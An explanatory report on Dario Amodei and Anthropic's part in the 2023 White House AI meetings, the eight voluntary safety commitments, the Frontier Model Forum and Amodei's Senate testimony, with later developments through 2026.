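# Dario Amodei, the 2023 White House meeting and the voluntary AI commitments

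## What happened at the White House in May and July 2023, and what part did Amodei play?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took part in two White House events on the risks of AI in 2023. On 4 May he and the heads of three other companies met privately with Vice President Kamala Harris. On 21 July he returned with representatives of six other companies to hear President Joe Biden announce eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, which carry no penalty if a company breaks them. Over the next five days, Amodei testified to the Senate, and Anthropic founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

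### Amodei and Anthropic in the spring of 2023

Amodei studied physics, took a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton and moved into machine learning in 2014, first at the Chinese search company Baidu and then at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. In 2016 he joined OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. He became vice president of research there and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, as his host recalled at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*. Both were large language models, systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text.

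Amodei gave his reasons for leaving OpenAI in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), an interview recorded at a conference that July. He said a group inside OpenAI held two beliefs more strongly than most of their colleagues: that models would keep improving almost indefinitely as developers put more computing power into them, and that computing power alone would not give a model its values, so somebody had to work on safety separately. *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger* (Mollman, 2023) quotes one unnamed former OpenAI employee, who said the founders' talk of safety often seemed "just a fig leaf for business concerns". OpenAI did not immediately reply to Fortune's request for comment.

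Amodei, his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), he told senators that the company "aims to lead by example" in making AI systems safer and more controllable.

Anthropic was by far the smallest of the four companies at the May meeting. In early February, Google had agreed to invest $300 million for a stake of about 10%, a deal that Mollman reported could value Anthropic at roughly $5 billion. Microsoft had just committed $10 billion to OpenAI, on top of $3 billion in earlier years. Each of the two start-ups at the meeting was therefore backed by one of the two larger companies. On 23 May, nineteen days after the meeting, Anthropic announced another $450 million from investors led by the venture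 firm Spark Capital, with Google again among them. By November 2026, Anthropic's market value had passed $1.5 trillion.

### The meeting of 4 May

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and by spring the large technology companies were hurrying to put chatbots into their products. In the same week as the White House meeting, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, resigned from Google so he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. *White House pushes tech CEOs to limit risks of AI*, McCabe's report in the New York Times, described the meeting as the first White House gathering of major AI chief executives since ChatGPT's release. The newspaper had obtained the invitation from Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, who proposed a frank discussion of the risks each side saw in current and near-term AI and how to address them.

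A senior official told reporters the government's aims the evening before the meeting, in the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023). Officials wanted to stress to the companies their role in reducing risk. One reporter asked whether the administration trusted the companies to check their products, given Silicon Valley's record with social media. The official did not answer directly, but said that many of the companies had already spoken of their responsibilities and that the White House wanted to talk about "how they're going to fulfill those pledges". Another reporter asked whether the meeting was a prelude to a request for legislation. The official said Biden had been clear that Congress needed to act, but did not announce a bill.

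The White House did not invite Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn’t invited* (Mollman, 2023), citing CNN, reports an official's explanation that the meeting concerned "companies currently leading in the space, especially on the consumer-facing product side". Anthropic fits "leading in the space" better than "consumer-facing". In February its chatbot was still in a limited test, while Meta ran some of the most widely used consumer products in the world. The choice of companies placed Anthropic, a two-year-old start-up, on a level with Google and Microsoft.

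The meeting took place in the Roosevelt Room and began at 11:45 in the morning. Bose and Shepardson (2023), in *Biden meets Microsoft, Google CEOs on AI dangers*, a Reuters report, gave its length as two hours; McCabe wrote only of more than an hour. On the companies' side sat Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent Alphabet. The government's side was a good deal larger. According to the readout that the White House released that afternoon, Harris brought nine senior officials:

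- Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary
- Arati Prabhakar, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy
- Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, and his deputy Bruce Reed
- Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser
- Susan Rice, the domestic policy adviser
- Lael Brainard, director of the National Economic Council
- Mike Donilon, a senior adviser to the president
- Stuart Delery, the White House counsel

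Biden only dropped in on the meeting. He said he hoped the group could "educate us" on what would best protect society, and told the executives, "What you're doing has enormous potential and enormous danger," a remark the Associated Press took from a video he posted on Twitter. According to the official account, his main message was that companies must make sure their products are safe and secure before releasing them.

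The discussion covered three subjects: the need for companies to be more open about their systems with policymakers, the public and others; the ability to test whether AI systems are safe, secure and effective; and security against malicious actors and attacks. Officials also asked the companies to follow the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework, two nonbinding guidance documents that the government had already published.

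The administration and the chief executives agreed on little beyond the need for more work on safeguards. The chief executives also committed to keep talking to the administration. The White House reported no pledge about any product, no deadline and no text to sign.

It also attributed no statements to Amodei or the other three. The companies said little afterwards. Pichai answered "yes" when reporters asked whether the meeting had been productive, and Nadella ignored their questions. Altman said the most, telling reporters that the companies were "surprisingly on the same page on what needs to happen". Anthropic declined an interview but sent a single sentence, which appears in Fox News' *Tech companies silent on details of AI meeting with Biden*. The company said it was honored to have met Harris and looked forward to more conversation about building and deploying "safer and more trustworthy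 AI systems".

No public account of what Amodei said in the room seems to exist. The closest is his answer at the Fortune conference in July, when the interviewer asked what he had been telling Harris, Biden and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. He said he had told them that the technology was moving faster than even its builders expected and that strong regulation would take about two years to put in place, so governments should write rules for where AI would be by then: "Don't regulate what's happening now." He had also told them that measuring a model's harms is harder than it looks, because a tester can ask a model a million questions, get a million harmless answers and miss the one question that draws out something very dangerous. He had therefore urged governments to work on the science of evaluation, which he said "generally made sense to them".

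Evaluation was one of the three subjects on 4 May, but this answer doesn't show who raised it that day or what Amodei said about it. He was summarising several conversations with two governments.

### What the government said and announced that day

Harris went further than the joint account. Harris (2023), in *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, said she had told the executives that the private sector has "an ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety and security of its products. The legal responsibility rested on existing laws, which she said every company must follow. A week earlier, four federal agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department's civil rights division, had promised to use their existing powers against harms from AI. She was more tentative about new law, saying that she and Biden would do their part by "advancing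 potential new regulations and supporting new legislation". She ended by looking forward to "follow through and follow up in the weeks to come".

The day's practical measures came out in the morning, before the executives sat down, so they were not results of the meeting. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) contained three:

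- The National Science Foundation would spend $140 million on seven new AI research institutes, bringing the national total to 25.
- The president's budget office would publish draft rules that summer on how federal agencies may use AI.
- Seven AI developers, including Anthropic, would open their models to public testing in August at DEF CON, a large hacker convention in Las Vegas.

The DEF CON exercise was the only measure that required anything of Anthropic, which would take part alongside Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia, Hugging Face and Stability AI. Thousands of people would probe the models on a platform built by Scale AI, and the companies would learn of any flaws so that they could fix them. The participants would use red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. This was a long-standing practice in computer security that officials now wanted to adapt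 to language models. Heather Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Associated Press that the exercise could be a novel way to test risks, though probably less thorough than a prolonged audit. When a reporter on the press call asked whether the testing would continue as new models came out, the official called it "an important first step" and promised more details later.

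### The event of 21 July

Fortune (2023) reported on 20 June that Zients's office was preparing federal actions on AI for the coming weeks, and that top White House officials were meeting on the subject two or three times a week. A month later, Biden announced an agreement with seven companies.

The four companies from May returned in July, joined by Amazon, Meta and Inflection AI, a start-up that made chatbots. Only one company representative appears in both the May readout and the July attendance list in Smith (2023), *Pool Reports of July 21, 2023*. The July titles below follow the official record, the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

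| Company | 4 May | 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Dario Amodei, chief executive |
| Google | Sundar Pichai, chief executive | Kent Walker, president of global affairs |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella, chairman and chief executive | Brad Smith, vice chair and president |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive | Greg Brockman, president and cofounder |
| Amazon | not present | Adam Selipsky, chief executive of Amazon Web Services |
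| Inflection AI | not present | Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive and cofounder |
| Meta | not present | Nick Clegg, president of global affairs |

Biden told the audience that he and Harris had met "these leaders" two months before and that most of them were there again. Four of the seven companies had been at the earlier meeting, but Amodei was the only company representative who attended both. Anthropic sent its chief executive, while Google, Microsoft and Meta each sent someone else. This difference shouldn't be overstated, because Anthropic was small and larger companies have senior executives who deal with governments full-time.

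Biden spoke for about five and a half minutes, again in the Roosevelt Room, while Harris was travelling to Florida. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he grouped the commitments under safety, security and trust, which were similar to the three subjects of the May discussion. Companies would test their systems before release and make the results public. They would guard their models against cyber threats and share good practice. They would also label AI-generated content, root out bias, protect privacy and shield children from harm. He added a promise to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

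Biden spoke of an "obligation" to make sure technology is safe before release and a "duty" to earn people's trust. He called the commitments "real" and "concrete", but also voluntary, so his language was stronger than the arrangement itself. He described them as "a promising step" and said that managing the risks of AI would take "some new laws, regulations, and oversight". He promised executive action within weeks and work with both parties on legislation, and cited social media as an example of the harm powerful technology can do without safeguards.

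Some of the commitments called for outside oversight of AI systems, but the Associated Press pointed out in *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I...* (2023) that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. James Steyer, the head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said that history suggested many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk on a voluntary pledge". Some experts and smaller competitors worried instead that the regulation under discussion would favor rich early leaders who could afford to comply.

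Amodei's only public role that day was to attend. Biden was the only speaker in the official transcript. Biden left without answering a reporter's question, and the seven executives followed him out to go to another meeting downstairs. Three days later, Daniela Amodei gave Anthropic's public reaction on Bloomberg Television, calling the meeting an "incredible first step" and stressing the need for "communication early and often" with policymakers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Co-Founder Praises Biden Meeting in Safe AI Effort* (2023). Her brother gave his own assessment to a Senate subcommittee the next day.

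### Chronology

- **4 May 2023:** Harris and senior officials meet Amodei, Altman, Nadella and Pichai at the White House, and Biden drops in.
- **21 July 2023:** Biden announces the voluntary commitments of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, with Amodei present.
- **25 July 2023:** Amodei testifies before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law.
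- **26 July 2023:** Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI found the Frontier Model Forum.

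## What did Anthropic commit to, and what was the Frontier Model Forum for?

Anthropic and the other six companies accepted eight commitments, which the White House published in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, grouped under safety, security and trust. Each has a one-line heading and at least a paragraph of detail, which can be much stronger or weaker than the heading. Some of the detail describes things a company either has or lacks, such as a prize scheme for people who find flaws. Other parts describe only a direction of work, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that a company had broken them. Five days after making the commitments, Anthropic helped found the Frontier Model Forum, which gave it a way to keep one of the eight.

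### Safety

Under the first commitment, companies test their models by red-teaming, using both their own staff and outsiders. They must develop a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" for every major public release of a new model within scope, and draw on independent experts. They agreed to give "significant attention" to five subjects:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as whether a system makes it easier to design, acquire or use a weapon
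- cyber capabilities, such as whether a system can help find or exploit weaknesses in software
- what a system can do once it interacts with other systems and tools, including whether it can control physical equipment
- whether a model can make copies of itself, or "self-replicate"
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

This is one of the firmer commitments, because a company would clearly break it by releasing a major new model within scope without any outside testing. But the companies did not agree to a standard for how thorough the testing should be, or to hold a model back if testers found something dangerous. The White House called the evaluation of models "an open area of scientific inquiry", which fits what Amodei had been telling governments, that testers can easily miss a harm.

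The second commitment is weaker because its heading is only to "work toward" sharing information among companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. A company can never clearly succeed or fail at working toward something. The detail contains one firm promise, to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared safety standards. Such a forum "can" help its members share information, but under a strict reading, a company could keep this promise by joining a body in which nobody shared anything.

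### Security

The third commitment has a vague heading, to "invest in" protecting model weights, but its details are more specific. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. For models within scope, companies will limit access to staff whose jobs require it, run a program to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". An auditor could check the first two fairly easily. Each company partly sets its own standard for the insider program, which should match the protection it gives its most valuable trade secrets.

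All of this concerns unreleased weights. In the announcement accompanying the full text, the White House added that companies would release weights only when they intended to and had considered the security risks. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a set of comments from researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre called that line "a gaping hole." Once weights are public, other people can remove a model's safeguards. Meta had released its Llama 2 models that same week, and Scharre noted that an uncensored version of one appeared within a day. The gap mattered less for Anthropic, which does not release the weights of its Claude models.

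The fourth commitment is the easiest to check, because it calls for a program that a company either has or doesn't have. Companies commit to establishing bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who responsibly report weaknesses in systems within scope, or to adding AI systems to their existing bug bounty programs. Anthropic listed several such programs on its transparency page in July 2026, though the commitment sets no minimum for the size of the rewards or the range of flaws they must cover.

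### Trust

The fifth commitment concerns AI-generated audio and images. Companies will mark such content with a watermark, an embedded signal that software can recognise, or with provenance data, a record of where the content came from. They will also build tools to check whether their own system made a particular piece of content. There is no deadline. The duty applies only to systems that a company introduces after it has developed its watermark, so a company that spends years on the watermark does not have to mark the output of anything it releases in the meantime.

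The fifth commitment does not cover text. Caleb Withers of CNAS called this a missed opportunity because the most powerful systems of the time mostly produced text, though he added that a user can defeat a text watermark by paraphrasing. The omission meant that almost none of the commitment applied to Anthropic. In July 2026 Anthropic still described Claude's output as text, plus a voice that reads text aloud, and the White House had exempted the default voices of AI assistants.

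The sixth commitment firmly commits companies to publishing reports on all significant new public releases within scope. The wording is weaker on what the reports contain. They "should" cover the safety evaluations a company has run, serious limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies may leave out findings on dangerous capabilities where disclosure would be irresponsible. This exemption is reasonable because a detailed account of how a model helps to make a weapon would itself be dangerous, but each company decides how far to use it.

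The last two commitments are the loosest. In the seventh, companies agree to prioritize research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, protecting children and managing risks proactively. It sets no budget, headcount or date, so almost any company with a safety team could say it complies. In the eighth, companies agree to support frontier AI systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer, to back education and training, and to help citizens understand the technology. Anthropic was already building frontier systems, so this commitment restrains it very little.

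### Which models the commitments cover

A scope clause near the top of the text limits any commitment that mentions particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's examples of that frontier were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The clause restricts five of the eight commitments, which cover red-teaming, model weights, bounties, watermarking and public reports. It does not restrict the other three, which are to join a forum, prioritize research and tackle society's problems.

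The commitments on red-teaming, bounties and public reports did not cover Claude 2, the best model Anthropic was then selling. They applied only to models more powerful than the existing frontier, and the White House listed Claude 2, which Anthropic had already released, as part of that frontier.

If Anthropic's next model had been better than Claude 2 but weaker than GPT-4, it would still have fallen outside the July wording, however large the improvement. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the September 2023 version for eight further companies, would have covered such a model because it compares new models with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". The September text never applied to Anthropic, but the table shows what it would have covered if it had.

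| Anthropic model | July 2023 wording | September 2023 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | Outside | Outside |
| A later, smaller model, weaker than Claude 2 | Outside | Outside |
| A later model, better than Claude 2 but weaker than GPT-4 | Outside | Inside |
| A later model, Anthropic's best so far, better than GPT-4 but weaker than a newer rival | Depends on the meaning of "current" | Inside |
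| A later model, better than every released model | Inside | Inside |

If "current" means July 2023, GPT-4 remains the benchmark, and the commitments cover more models as the industry improves. If it means the date of each release, they cover only models more powerful than any before them. Tim Fist of CNAS seems to have read it the first way, since he wrote that the commitments would not apply to systems no more capable than "today's best". The White House also gave no test for "overall more powerful", which leaves room for argument when one model is better at programming and another at biology. Later laws avoid that problem by counting the computing operations used in training. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the threshold as 10^25 operations in EU law and 10^26 in the laws of California and New York.

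Fist thought the scope of the July commitments covered an important class of systems, and that the seven companies included most of those able to build them. But he said it also seemed to leave out narrow systems, which do one kind of task well and can also be dangerous. Withers described researchers who had used an AI tool for discovering medicines to find thousands of potential chemical weapons. Fist wanted narrow systems regulated, but thought voluntary commitments on them were nearly impossible because so many more organisations can build them. He also wanted companies to have a way to prove they had kept their promises, especially on security, where doing something "on paper" can fall well short of reducing the risk.

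### How long they last, and who else signed

Companies "intend" to keep the commitments until regulations on "substantially the same issues" take effect. There is no end date, so the commitments did not lapse when Biden left office. The clause does not specify whether the regulations must be federal, how much overlap is substantial, or who decides. A law on safety reports might replace the sixth commitment without affecting bug bounties, and it is unclear whether the commitments would then end one at a time or all together. The White House expected law to follow, as Biden had said at the event, and called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

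Officials repeated the point on 12 September 2023, when Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined the commitments. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action". Several of the eight were not competing to build the most powerful general model, which is probably why their scope clause compared each company's new models with its own existing ones. Under the July wording, many of them might never have released a model that the commitments covered.

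The September text was also looser in places. It stated that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI, and its list of red-teaming subjects applied only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". On 26 July 2024, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* that Apple had become the sixteenth company to sign.

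### The founding of the Frontier Model Forum

The second commitment let companies establish a forum or join one. On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the same four companies that had met Harris in May, established the Frontier Model Forum. Their joint announcement (Anthropic, 2023) did not mention the White House commitments, but its wording is close enough to theirs to show the connection. Its examples of problems for the Forum to work on are climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats, which the eighth commitment lists in the same order. The Forum's plan for sharing information among companies and governments matches the second commitment.

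The founders gave the Forum four aims:

- to advance safety research and make independent, standardized evaluations of models possible
- to identify best practices for developing and releasing frontier models
- to share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies
- to support uses of AI that address society's greatest challenges

For the first year, the Forum's founding companies planned a public library of tests for frontier models and research in areas such as mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behavior. They also promised an advisory board, a charter and funding, none of which existed yet.

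An organisation could join if it developed and deployed frontier models, showed a strong commitment to their safety, and was willing to take part in the Forum's work. The founders defined frontier models as large systems that can do many kinds of task and that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". This definition has the same problem as the July scope clause, because a model stops exceeding the best existing models once it is one of them. Read literally, it might often have excluded even the founders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets more workable criteria. A company must now prove that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release, and support the Forum financially for at least three years.

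In the announcement, Amodei said Anthropic believed that AI had "the potential to fundamentally change how the world works", and that the Forum would play "a vital role in coordinating best practices and sharing research". He mentioned government as one of several partners. He did not describe the Forum as setting or enforcing rules, and its founders gave it no power to do either.

### Safety body or lobby

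Some of the press took a less friendly view of the Forum. Confino (2023), in the Fortune article *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, described it as a trade organisation that the companies had formed to help craft regulation, and the headline suggested that it "may be the first true A.I. lobby". Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard and has written a book on lobbying, told Confino that whenever an organisation tries to influence policymaking, it can count as lobbying. Fagan argued that companies speak for their shareholders, and that legislators would have to rely on them because only insiders know exactly how a model was built. He said it was up to policymakers to prevent undue influence. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI referred Confino to the announcement, and Anthropic did not respond.

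The charge is accurate under Fagan's broad definition. Working with policymakers was one of the Forum's stated aims, and the founders offered to contribute to the work of the G7 and the OECD, two groups of mostly rich countries. But they mainly announced a program of research and technical standards, and the announcement included no position on any bill. Another criticism was that the Forum would achieve too little. Futurism's *Extracurricular Clubhouse* dismissed it as "mostly symbolic" for the time being, because the government could not enforce its rules through fines or other penalties. Both criticisms could be right, since a body with no power over its members may still influence legislators.

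### What the Forum has done since

On 25 October 2023, the founders announced a first director and a research fund in a joint statement, which OpenAI also published as *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). The director was Chris Meserole, who had led work on AI at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute. The AI Safety Fund started with more than $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropic donors, much less than Anthropic had raised in its own funding round that May. It was set up to pay independent researchers to develop new ways of evaluating and red-teaming models.

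The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* calls the fund an important part of fulfilling the founders' White House pledge to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities. The fund serves that purpose, but it awards research grants, not the bounties, contests or prizes that the fourth commitment requires. It also later became somewhat less independent of the industry. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund at first but announced its own closure in June 2025. The Forum has managed the money directly since then, according to its *AI Safety Fund*.

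Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024, ten months after making the July commitments. To join, they had to show that they were deploying frontier models or actively working toward them, and that they had a record of building in safety measures. Inflection AI is the only company from the July event that is not a member. The Forum's *Updates* page dates its briefs on basic security practices and on early best practices for safety evaluations to 31 July 2024.

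Information sharing took longer. The Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on what they could share and what legal protection they needed. All the members signed an agreement in March 2025, twenty months after the launch. As set out in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three kinds of information:

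- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards
- threats, such as people trying to gain unauthorized access to a model
- worrying capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

The agreement is voluntary and at first covered only member companies, although the founding plan had included governments and others. The Forum has not published the full text, and one participant in an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, could not tell how members would enforce the agreement, "if at all".

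In February 2026 the Forum reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them make their models safer. Its *Progress Update* gives no count of reports and no example of a flaw that one company fixed after a warning from another, so outsiders have little basis for judging how much the exchange matters. The Forum also said it planned to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. It would still arrange sharing with governments "as needed". When Meserole (2026) testified to a congressional subcommittee in June, the Forum still had six members.

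Three of the Forum's four founders have since turned to a separate organisation for stronger standards. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies had at first wanted a body under federal supervision, but later hoped to launch one without government oversight by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that it would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. It is modelled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves.

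The planned body would also work out how companies should carry out the voluntary safety promises they already made, according to 李's Chinese-language report *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry about risk by creating a new institution.

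## What did Amodei say these steps could and could not achieve?

On 25 July 2023, four days after the White House event, Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that voluntary steps by AI companies were useful but not enough. Companies could test their own models, warn one another of dangers and set an example, but they could not control what anyone else did. He wanted Congress to require safety tests for new models and to keep any that failed off the market, with the rules in place by 2025 or 2026.

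Amodei made this case in writing and then under oath, alongside the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), includes his answers when senators and the other witnesses pressed for more.

### Why private action was not enough

Amodei began his argument with the speed of AI progress. In his written testimony, he estimated the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the effectiveness of the algorithms. He said the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or about 30 to 400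 times over two years. He concluded that Congress should write policy for AI as it would be in two or three years.

This calculation covers only what goes into a model, so he needed separate evidence that its abilities could be dangerous. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people misuse biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks. The team found that existing models could fill in some of those steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years if developers did not add safeguards.

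He called this forecast "a straightforward extrapolation", but gave few details and offered senators a private briefing instead. Secrecy makes sense for this subject, but it meant the public had to rely largely on the word of a company that sells AI.

Amodei said Anthropic had already reduced the risk in its own model by training it to be less likely to answer dangerous requests and building systems to catch users who broke its rules. But other people could build a dangerous model from scratch, steal one from a company's servers, or repurpose an open-source model if a powerful enough one became available. He told the senators, "However, private action is not enough," a sentence that does not appear in his written testimony.

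When Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, raised open models, Amodei said that a company that runs its own model can monitor how people use it, change it or cut off a user, but can do none of this once it has released the weights. He thought the open models of 2023 carried fairly limited risks and that small and medium ones could do more good than harm, but he worried about the larger ones that would follow.

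Amodei wrote that he was building AI despite the danger because its benefits would be profound, adversaries would take the lead if the United States gave up the technology, and the best defences against powerful AI often require powerful AI. The last reason is central to Anthropic's strategy, because it gives a safety-minded company grounds to stay at the frontier.

### What he said about the commitments

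Amodei wrote that the voluntary commitments bound "some companies (including Anthropic)" to do the kind of testing he wanted, but that law could go further by mandating tests for all models and requiring them to meet set standards before release. The release requirement matters because the July text did not oblige companies to hold back a model that tested badly.

Amodei was somewhat imprecise about which models he meant. He also described his proposal as one for "new and more powerful models", and his remarks on small open models suggest that he didn't want every model tested.

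Amodei called the watermarking commitment "very helpful", but said it would benefit from a law requiring labels. Only software can detect a watermark, while viewers can see a label, which has to be added by whoever shows the content. He suggested that companies and researchers could do more on watermarks and Congress more on labels. A promise by seven developers could hardly solve the labeling problem, because most people who spread fake videos have made no such promise. Senator Amy Klobuchar doubted that a label would help much if it appeared only at the end of a fake political advertisement. Bengio pointed out that people could also adapt open models cheaply, and that some of those people would not obey a watermarking law.

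The third subject was warning others about dangers. Anthropic was piloting a process for telling other AI companies about risks it found, including those in biology. Blumenthal said companies that discovered an alarming failure had no duty to report it and nowhere to report it to. Amodei supported a reporting requirement and did not think it would hold back innovation. He said that much of this work was happening "on voluntary terms" and that some of it appeared in the commitments, but that many of the necessary laws and procedures were missing. The Frontier Model Forum's slow progress toward its information-sharing agreement supports his point.

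Amodei also hoped for a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a safer practice and its rivals feel pressure to match it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he wrote, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own observation, and he gave no figures for it. The pressure works only on companies that care about the same recruits, customers or press coverage, so it does nothing about a thief.

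### His three proposals to Congress

Amodei asked for three kinds of policy:

- **A secure supply chain.** The government would keep chipmaking equipment, AI chips and trained models away from bad actors. Frontier developers, including Anthropic, would have to meet strict cybersecurity standards.
- **A testing and auditing regime.** New models would have to pass safety tests during development and before release, including tests by third parties and government experts. Threats to national security would come first, but tests could also cover bias, misinformation, privacy and a model's capacity to escape human control.
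- **Money for measurement.** Congress would fund research on how to test AI, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, overseeing the work.

He compared future AI models to cars and airplanes, which are useful but can kill people if they are badly designed. But he admitted that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and that it was hard to find all of a model's bad behaviors without first releasing it widely. If the government couldn't measure a risk, he said, the whole regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp". His second proposal therefore depended on his third. He wanted the tests to change as researchers learned more, as airplane tests had in the early years of flight.

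Amodei also conceded that rigorous standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He hoped the standards would instead lead companies to compete on safety. He meant his supply chain proposal to make a slowdown tolerable, because a secure American lead would give the country "breathing room" to regulate its own companies.

### Where the senators and other witnesses went further

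Blumenthal praised the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable". As an example, he later said that Anthropic had worked with leading biosecurity experts for months, while another company, which he did not name, had basically used graduate students for the same task. Amodei declined to criticise other companies. He agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise, but warned against relying on fixed requirements, because a test that looks reliable can turn out not to be.

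Russell wanted the government to force companies to withdraw systems that broke certain rules, such as by defaming real people or helping terrorists build biological weapons. His reason was partly economic. He had seen estimates that about $10 billion a month was going into start-ups trying to build human-level AI, and no agency could match that, but the threat of a recall would make companies spend their own money on understanding their systems. Amodei agreed that the government needed a way to recall models. He preferred to catch dangers before release, but expected at least one model to pass its tests and then prove unsafe.

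Bengio objected that the companies that signed the commitments probably had different ideas of what counts as a dangerous system. He wanted the government to write a definition and keep updating it. Amodei's testimony did not fill this gap, because he called for tests with a pass standard but did not say what result should count as a failure.

Bengio and Russell both wanted a single agency for AI. Amodei said he was "very agnostic" about whether Congress created one or extended the powers of existing agencies, as long as it acted fast.

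Senator Josh Hawley worried instead that a handful of companies would control the technology. He asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, and Amodei confirmed that press reports of its size were broadly correct, adding that Google controlled no board seats. When Amodei described Anthropic's efforts to make its models ethical, Hawley replied that ethics was "in the eye of the beholder". The three proposals offered little to address Hawley's concern about control, because a safety test can show whether a model helps with weapons but does not change who owns the model or profits from it.

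### The biology forecast three years later

The two-to-three-year period in Amodei's forecast ended in July 2026. The evidence suggests that he was right about the direction but probably expected the change too soon.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Using AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This counts against the early end of Amodei's forecast, at least for people without training, but it does not settle the question for later models or for people who already have some expertise.

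In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, from September 2026, however, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of the company's two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns weapons that are not novel. This is weaker evidence of danger than a successful trial would be, because a developer may treat a model as dangerous when it cannot rule the danger out.

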